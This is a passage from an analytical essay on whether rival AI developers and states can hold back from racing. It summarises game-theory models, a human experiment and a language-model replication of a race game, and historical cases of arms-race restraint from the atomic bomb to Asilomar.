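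Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that a tight race makes agreements less stable, because either side could secretly speed up and win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races to use risky technologies, gives a reason to prefer a tight race anyway. Between bitter rivals, a follower that is capable but behind may gamble on an unsafe technology, and the shared danger falls if the follower catches up. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite: in their model, a follower close behind forces the leader to cut safety.

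A close race can therefore make an agreement both more valuable and harder to keep. The larger the lead a cheater would need, the easier the agreement is to keep. In the calibration used in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an agreement between equals holds only if a decisive advantage requires a lead of at least 6.9 months. If three months were enough, either country could win by cheating before the other had time to respond.

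## Can rivals hold back over time without a binding treaty?

In most of the games above, each side chooses once, but AI companies and governments choose again every few months, after seeing some of what their rivals have done. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what it would take to enforce one. In a repeated game, the rivals may be able to enforce restraint themselves by threatening to resume racing.

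### Why repetition helps, and how a final prize spoils it

Suppose two companies choose every year between pacing and racing. Each earns 3 in a year when both pace and 1 when both race. A company that races alone earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. If they played for only one year, this would be a prisoner's dilemma and both would race. But suppose each company paces until the other one races, then races forever, a strategy called a *grim trigger*. Compared with continued pacing, a company that races first gains 2 that year and loses 2 in every later year. Neither company therefore benefits from racing first if they expect the contest to last, on average, at least one year beyond the current one.

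The threat to punish cheating fails if both rivals know which year will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final year, so both will race then. Since they will race in the final year anyway, neither has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If neither knows when the contest will end, a rival that cheats could still be punished later, so the threat can work.

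A winner-takes-all prize makes it even harder for rivals to keep holding back, because a company that cheats can win the prize and end the contest. Suppose the contest has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each year. Pacing is then worth 30 in total to a company, and cheating is worth 14. Now add a prize of 1,000 that nobody wins while both companies pace. Cheating becomes the better choice if a year of racing alone has more than about a 1.6 percent chance of winning the prize. For a prize of 100, the chance must be above about 18 percent.

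The last-invention claim implies that the winner of the AI race gets an enormous prize and the loser can't retaliate. People who believe this have good reason to expect a rival to cheat even after years of cooperation. If a lead in AI is only an ordinary advantage, the loser will still be competing next year, so its threat to speed up gives a rival some reason not to cheat.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

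Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, add the possibility of disaster. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing firm. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

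Let α be the yearly rate at which racing raises a firm's own profit, and β the rate at which a racing rival lowers it. Compared with pacing together at speed *g*, racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to each firm's growth. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α. What the firms do depends on how these two amounts compare with λ, the yearly rate at which racing brings disaster. (If the danger grows during the race, λ is the constant rate that would cost a racing firm just as much.)

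- When λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent pacing can't hold. Either firm would do better by racing, whatever the other did in response.
- When λ is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that each is the best reply to a rival who does the same.
- When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival who never did.

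The table uses invented numbers, with α at 40 percent and β at 30 percent. It assumes that the danger jumps to a constant level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold.

| Speed of safety research (*g*) | Pacing can't hold if the yearly risk rate is below | Racing and pacing are both possible | Constant racing can't hold above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% to 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1% to 4% | 4% |

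The middle range has width (1 − *g*)β, so it would vanish if neither firm's progress hurt the other. Within it, both firms would prefer to pace, and they can do so without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if racing is a credible punishment, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms like pacing at least as much as a permanent race. But both firms will race if each expects the other to.

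In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down. If its rival will also slow down after catching up, the result is permanent safety. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the firm's initial profit and racing is worth 0.3448, so the firm races to avoid a 1.5 percent loss.

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races and the leader eventually waits for it, so the two pace together steadily only once the lead is gone. This outcome would not satisfy American officials who want to pace and stay ahead. If the frontier is already far beyond the safety threshold, it is too late for pacing and both firms keep racing, because existing systems would stay dangerous during a pause and safety research would take too long to catch up.

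### Why faster safety research may not end the race

In the table, raising the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the risk at which constant racing stops being an equilibrium from 20 percent to 4 percent. If the risk beyond the threshold is fixed, fast enough safety research would always end the racing equilibrium.

This changes if the risk starts at zero and rises steadily with distance beyond the threshold. When safety research is nearly as fast as a racing firm, the firm pulls ahead only slowly, so racing gains it little but also adds little danger. Both effects shrink in proportion to 1 − *g*, so neither comes to outweigh the other as *g* approaches 1. If the risk rises gradually enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close safety research comes to matching the firm's speed.

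The firms in the model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. On the other hand, no firm in the model can win permanently, because its rival can always start racing again. The results therefore fit a race for an ordinary competitive edge better than a race for control of all later discovery.

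### What rivals can see

A threat to retaliate works only if rivals can detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let each firm keep new models internal for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead before its rival can react, and the lead is bigger the longer models stay hidden. The next table applies their formula to the first row of the table above, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year.

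| Yearly risk rate beyond the safety threshold | Longest hidden period at which pacing still holds |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 10% | 3.3 years |
| 15% | 8 years |
| 20% or more | Any length |

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for about three and a half months before the public got a comparable model. Whether that delay is too long for rivals to keep holding back depends almost entirely on how dangerous they think racing is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the companies, so that rivals would learn about internal progress before deployment.

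This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. The results differ because of when teams can act on what they know. In the older model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can't respond to what a rival does next. In the newer one, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of this discourages the rival from trying. If the AI race has a decisive finish, the older result may apply again near the end, when there is no time left to respond, so openness could help for years and then become dangerous in the final months.

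Openness can also backfire before either firm has stopped. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops does so permanently, its rival finds out after a random delay, and each firm worries that the other may be the kind that never stops. If news travels too slowly, racing forever is an equilibrium. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rival that is willing to stop will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until its rival stops, and if both firms wait for the other, neither stops.

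In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the firms can still stop together when news takes less than seven months or more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, but not when it takes somewhere in between. Such low trust is enough only because racing is extremely dangerous in this example, with about a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year.

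### How long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* covers a pause between two countries, which pay for monitoring and go back to racing if they detect cheating. In its main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which makes cheating quicker. The follower would need only 8.6 months after a year of the pause, and 5.7 after two years. The countries need more monitoring as the time to detect a cheater shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the pause to about 32 months, while doubling it would mean they never agreed to one.

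Deterrence doesn't require very reliable detection. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. This works only if the follower's view of the payoffs matches the one used in the model. If the follower cheated anyway, it would have a 68 percent chance of not being caught in time.

The last-invention claim matters here because it affects what length of lead would be decisive. The table shows how long two equally capable countries could keep up a pause.

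| Lead needed for a decisive advantage | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| 6 months | It never starts |
| 9 months | Month 6 |
| 12 months | Month 12 |
| 18 months | Month 23 |

The exact number of months depends on invented payoffs, but a shorter decisive lead always leaves less time to respond to cheating. The table also shows a problem with the pacing equilibrium in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which begins with the follower catching up. Two equal countries may trust the arrangement less than a leader and a follower would, because either could pull ahead as soon as it cheated.

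The countries could extend the pause by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research and checking that both do it. In the main example, the pause then lasts about 25 months instead of 19. Safety research makes the pause more valuable to both sides, so they have more to lose by breaking it and are willing to pay more for monitoring.

### How much of the race is about winning?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper published in November, divides a company's incentive to race into three parts. The first is ordinary discounting, because companies would rather have profits sooner. The second is shared hazard, because a company that speeds up endangers all its rivals as well as itself but counts only its own losses. The third is the contest for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it finishes earlier.

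Gan measures each part by how much danger a month of delay would have to remove before a company accepted it. The units are roughly percentage points when the risk is small. With *N* companies, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share π of what the companies stand to gain, and a number κ for how much a month's head start improves the odds, a racing company's threshold is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

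For three companies, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent, π at one half and κ at 7.5 percent. Discounting then contributes 0.25 percentage points, shared hazard 0.50 and the contest 7.5, for a total of 8.25. A rule that set the same pace for all three would leave only the 0.25 from discounting, because it would account for the danger to every company and wouldn't change anyone's chance of winning.

The scenario begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The table shows what happens between those two points when Gan removes one or both of the last two incentives.

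| What drives the companies | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three incentives | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No shared-hazard problem | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting only (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest before fixing the shared-hazard problem achieves 91 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. Removing it afterward adds only 39 percent, because the companies have already slowed a great deal. The average of the two is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, so we can't safely conclude that the contest is most of the problem.

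The 7.5 is also an inference rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then worked out how strong the contest must be to explain that. The 7.5 would therefore include the effect of anything else that makes companies hurry, such as investors' impatience or fear of China. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

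In the model, the race is faster when more companies compete. The chance of catastrophe would be 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four. If only one of three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

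Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Still, if it led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the companies would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent.

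According to Gan, a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that each company picks one pace at the start and keeps it. Companies therefore can't respond to a broken pledge, which rules out the threat that sustains pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

In the model, companies would also choose the slow pace without a rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep a lot private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

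### People playing the race

Unlike the firms in economists' models, people don't calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them up to play a race for money. They told each participant to run a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

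In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent if every choice was unsafe.

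The prize made cheating very tempting. In a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe, a player who did the same would tie and earn 59 units. Playing unsafe once would win the whole prize and earn about 99 units on average, even with the maximum risk set at 90 percent, because one unsafe round in nine carried only a 10 percent risk. The rival could draw level again by playing unsafe in the next round, so retaliation worked unless the race ended first.

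Neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions held up. People played unsafe about as often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict how they played. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their rivals. If the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds that the player would play unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had played unsafe.

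The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an unsafe move. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds fell with each step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these later findings are exploratory and don't establish cause and effect.

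If people do copy their rivals, both recklessness and restraint spread from one side to the other. That is some evidence against the idea that a rival will take advantage of anyone who slows down.

### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

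Most of the models also played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar records together and found 11 common patterns of play, all of which people used. Every Claude Opus 5 record fit one of two patterns, both of which began with each side playing a safe round. GPT-5.4-nano's average looked human, with unsafe play 54 percent of the time, but more than half of its records fit none of the 11 patterns.

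The models' choices may not reflect a good understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of those about the new state of the race after a move and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. In another test, changing the story around the same game changed how often the model played unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story affected its play only when P meant safe. They didn't run the same audit on the seven models they compared with people, so those models' choices may also depend heavily on the wording.

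Language models can be unreliable predictors of how a foreign government would behave. Two models given identical rules can produce opposite forecasts, and changing the wording can also change a forecast.

### From players to governments

The human experiment resembles a race between states in that the rival's moves are visible, the end is uncertain and the prize for finishing ahead is large. But a reckless player risked only their own winnings, whereas a country that lost control of its AI could bring disaster on its rival too. The experiment therefore can't show whether people hold back when the danger is shared, and shared danger is what drives restraint in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

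Players also knew the exact rules. They could see how far ahead their rival was and look up what each move would cost. The American and Chinese governments can't agree with their own experts on the size of the gap, let alone on the probability of a catastrophe. Governments also have options the players lacked, such as sabotage, trade sanctions or sharing the benefits. Companies, armies and elections affect their decisions too.

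Even so, Fudenberg and Koh's proof refutes the idea that selfish rivals can never hold back without a treaty, since the firms in their model care only about profit and still hold back under the right conditions. To find out whether the United States and China meet those conditions, someone would have to estimate how dangerous racing is, how long either country could hide a breach, and how long a lead would have to be before the other could no longer respond.

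## What happened in earlier races and when states held back?

Governments in earlier arms races also had to guess how far along their rivals were and whether those rivals would match any restraint. Many of the archives are now open, so historians can compare what each side believed with what its rival was doing.

### The German atomic bomb

The United States began work on an atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would get one first. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, quotes a June 1942 memo by Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had no access to intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German scientists were as good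 as American ones and might have started earlier.

That was a sensible assumption in early 1942. According to the Deutsches Museum, the two projects had achieved similar results up to that summer, and one German physicist had argued for continued funding on the grounds that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. The Americans then started building factories. German Army Ordnance had asked its scientists when they could deliver a weapon, and they had said it would take enormous resources and wouldn't be ready soon. Army Ordnance therefore kept the work at laboratory scale, according to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, while Germany spent about as much on rockets as the Americans spent on the bomb.

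The Germans also misjudged the race, thinking it very unlikely that anyone else would build an atomic bomb during the war. When the physicist Werner Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima as a prisoner in England, he at first blamed the report on "some dilettante in America", according to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024).

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was no longer in the race. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making meaningful progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any doubt remained. In June 1944, the Secretary of War used the past tense when he told members of Congress about the race with Germany. In November, the scientist leading an Allied mission to inspect captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely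 to get one in a reasonable time. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist Wellerstein names as having left Los Alamos once the race was clearly over. The project had begun as a way to deter a German bomb, but the United States went on to use two bombs on Japan, which had none.

Winning the race to build the atomic bomb gave the United States a four-year monopoly but little control over Soviet behaviour. It may also have started the next race, with the Soviet Union. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States paying for the bomb without credible reports of the German project, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American one. The Soviet Union would probably still have built a bomb eventually, but perhaps years later.

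The original decision still wasn't foolish, because a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been a catastrophe, and in 1942 nobody outside Germany could rule it out. Groves's position in 1944 is harder to defend as a general rule, because it is almost impossible to prove that a rival has no secret project. A government that waits for such proof is unlikely ever to slow down.

### The missile gap

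In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The table compares the forecasts with later figures. It draws on the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the intelligence memo *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an intelligence estimate from September 1961.

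| Soviet ICBMs in | Air Force forecast | CIA forecast | Army and Navy forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 (forecast in 1957) | 500 | 100 | | 2 at the end of the year |
| Mid-1961 (forecast in 1960) | 200 | 150 | 50 | 10 to 25, estimated that September |
| Mid-1963 (forecast in 1960) | 700 | 400 | 200 | 75 to 125, forecast in September 1961 |

The United States had at least as many deployed ICBMs as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed gap.

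The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the early estimates of Soviet missile strength reasonable but wrong. One problem was that they described what Soviet factories could produce. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the latest estimate was the first to describe what the Soviet Union would probably do. Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

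Both sides also had reasons to exaggerate. The U.S. Air Force, which consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, stood to get more missiles of its own. John F. Kennedy, running for president, used the gap against the party in power. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. A government that is behind in AI could have the same motive to exaggerate its progress, and companies that want subsidies or lighter regulation have a motive to believe it.

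Better photographs from aircraft and satellites ended the scare in 1961. They also confirmed that the Soviet missile programme was large, as Americans had believed, but that it was mainly building medium-range missiles, which the public argument had mostly ignored. The September estimate put the number of launchers for these missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

By then the United States was building far more missiles than it needed to match the real Soviet force. According to Weapons and Warfare, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, explained in 1967 that the United States had built its missiles because the Soviet Union had the factories to expand its small stock and the United States couldn't be sure of Soviet intentions. Khrushchev's bluff had therefore helped put his country further behind. He sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to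 make up for this, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs for the rest of the decade and had more of them than the United States by about 1970, so the large and real American lead lasted less than ten years.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The debate over the hydrogen bomb is the closest historical match for the argument about AI, because the bomb's opponents proposed restraint before anyone knew how to build it. An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse. Designers can make the explosion as big as they like by adding fuel. In 1949, scientists expected the Super to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan.

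The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August. In response, the physicist Edward Teller and others called for an all-out effort to build the Super. York (1975) recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that they said the Soviet Union was bound to get one eventually, and that forgoing it would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether the United States should make building a hydrogen bomb a high priority. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, met on October 29 and 30, and none of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they objected that it would be useful mainly for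 killing civilians in enormous numbers.

The advisers disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, favored unilateral restraint and wanted the United States to give up the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi favored something closer to conditional restraint, with the United States inviting other countries to join a pledge. Fermi and Rabi thought Americans could probably detect a rival's test even without inspections.

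Both groups considered what would happen if the Soviet Union went ahead anyway. The majority answered that an American programme wouldn't deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used the weapon, the United States could reply about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the same report, the advisers recommended strengthening the atomic arsenal that would make holding back safe. They wanted to expand production of bomb material, develop atomic weapons for the battlefield and continue research on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

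President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. Neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

### York's estimate of what waiting would have cost

The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb, Mike, in November 1952. Mike exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT, but it weighed more than 50 tons. In March 1954, the United States tested a version that a plane could carry. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its energy from fusion in August 1953, but the design could not be scaled up, and the bomb was less powerful than the largest American atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after Mike.

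Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what might have happened if Truman had followed the advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have carried on and that its August 1953 test would have set off an American crash programme. The Mike test had come about 33 months after Truman's decision. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have reached a similar test in the spring of 1956. York thought it might have gone faster, because computers had improved and physicists would have learned from the boosted bombs.

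| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First large Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | Roughly 1 to 3 years | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

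The Soviet test comes later in the middle column because York thought Mike had helped the Soviet programme. Mike proved that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to how the bomb worked. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews later argued that the fallout could have revealed the essential secret, that the fuel had been strongly compressed. They found that British scientists had learned this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. However, Wellerstein's *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (2012) notes that Soviet scientists have said they bungled their analysis of Mike's fallout.

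Even if the Soviets learned nothing from the fallout of the American Mike test, news of the test affected their programme. A month later, Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb programme, ordered its leaders to put every effort into the fusion bomb they were already developing. A rumour that somebody has solved a famous mathematical problem can spur other mathematicians in the same way.

In York's worst case, the Soviet Union would have been first by up to five months. York thought this would hardly have mattered, because building a large number of weapons takes several years after a first test. Wellerstein adds that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 200, and bomber bases much closer to its opponent. It also had an atomic bomb with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT, which it could have used on any target that required an explosion that large.

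The dates in York's table are more precise than they should be. The American design depended on an idea that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had in early 1951, while scientists were preparing a test that the government had ordered in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Wellerstein asks whether they would have had the idea without Truman's programme. Nobody can say when they would have had it, and a delay of two or three years would have given the Soviet Union a substantial lead in hydrogen bombs. The United States would still have had its atomic arsenal, so York's main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact dates.

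York also saw some hope that a delay would have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both in power and could negotiate a ban, but he put the chance at much less than even. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that he believed Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on.

If Sakharov was right, the fifth premise of the arms-race argument was true of the Soviet Union in 1950, but waiting would probably still have done the United States little harm. The United States had another way to deter an attack, so the harm from losing the lead (*L* in the first section's calculation) was small.

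### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain were about to begin theirs, and they went ahead. In August the three countries agreed to negotiate a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September, and the Americans and British stopped at the end of October, when the talks began. The Soviet Union stopped too after two more tests in the first days of November.

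No treaty required the pause in nuclear testing. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it didn't. The pause lasted almost three years, and no evidence has emerged of a Soviet nuclear explosion during it. American scientists secretly carried out very small experiments at Los Alamos to check that weapons wouldn't go off by accident, but these released almost no nuclear energy.

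The Soviet Union ended the pause in September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. A series that big takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but needed until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere.

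The Americans had therefore lost about seven months in one kind of testing. This angered Kennedy, and it gave Soviet designers results that American designers didn't yet have. But the United States carried out nearly 100 tests in 1962, and it still had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

In the previous section's models, the key factor is how long a cheater can go undetected. Big nuclear tests were easy to detect, so neither side could expect to hide one for long. Preparations were much easier to hide, so the side that planned to leave the moratorium got a head start without breaking it. A country could similarly honour a pause in training large AI models while buying chips and building data centres for the day the pause ended.

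States limited testing again after the moratorium failed. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did too. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. The treaty succeeded partly because it left out underground tests, which were harder to detect and which both sides wanted to continue.

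### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. Nixon's advisers had concluded that these weapons were unreliable on the battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap, so an American programme risked showing weaker countries how to threaten the United States.

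The Soviet Union appeared to follow when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no system of inspections. At about the same time, the Soviet Union began a huge expansion of its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

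For well over a decade, Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme but had no proof. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that plausible. Firm evidence came only when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

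This is the worst record of the three cases of state restraint, and it supports people who say that a rival will cheat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret, so they may have thought they were only keeping up.

The Soviet Union's large-scale cheating harmed the United States less than one might expect. American nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack, and the United States had seen little value in the weapons it gave up. The Soviet programme did put Americans at risk, since its planners wanted to load diseases onto long-range missiles, but a rival American weapons programme wouldn't have protected anyone from anthrax. Vaccines and medicines might have, and Nixon had kept the research on those. Soviet citizens are the only people the secret programme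 is known to have killed in large numbers.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

By the end of the Cold War, both superpowers had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, mines and torpedoes. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried that the Soviet Union might fall apart and lose track of some of its weapons. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on its ships. He also took American bombers off alert and asked the Soviet Union to make similar cuts.

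Mikhail Gorbachev did so eight days later, and Yeltsin added to Gorbachev's promises in January 1992. By comparison, the two countries had taken nine years to negotiate the START treaty on long-range weapons, which they signed in July 1991.

The United States carried out its cuts. Russia also made very large ones, and its officials later said that they had reduced short-range weapons by three quarters. But the promises included no inspections, so nobody outside Russia could check. The American government has since concluded that Russia didn't keep all its promises. By outside estimates, Russia now has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range nuclear weapons and the United States has about 200.

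Whether the United States lost anything depends on how much those weapons matter. In 1991 they seemed nearly useless to the United States, because the Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe and there was no longer a threat of invasion. Some American strategists have since worried about the imbalance, particularly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Still, Bush got what he most wanted, because by the spring of 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved, all the short-range weapons in the other republics had gone to Russia.

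Bush didn't make his cuts conditional on a Soviet reply, but the way he announced them invited one and made it easier for Gorbachev to overrule his generals. Both governments were more afraid of losing control of the weapons than of each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes this situation as favourable to restraint, and people who want to slow AI think the United States and China are in the same situation.

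### Restraint in genetics

In 1974, prominent American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were strictest for the most dangerous experiments. American funding agencies soon adopted similar rules.

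Researchers generally respected the pause and lost little by doing so. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was founded in 1976, and its scientists had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. Governments relaxed the rules as it became clear that most of the experiments were safe.

But few people had yet found a way to make money from recombinant DNA when the pause began, and most of the researchers were academics who depended on public funding and on each other's good opinion. The rules that came out of Asilomar had no effect, however, on the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the government expanded in the 1970s partly to take advantage of genetic engineering.

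Governments and scientists have also held back from creating gene-edited babies, who would pass the changes on to their descendants. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) regards human genetic modification as a notable case because countries have converged on restraint without a formal agreement, even though the technology might make them more competitive.

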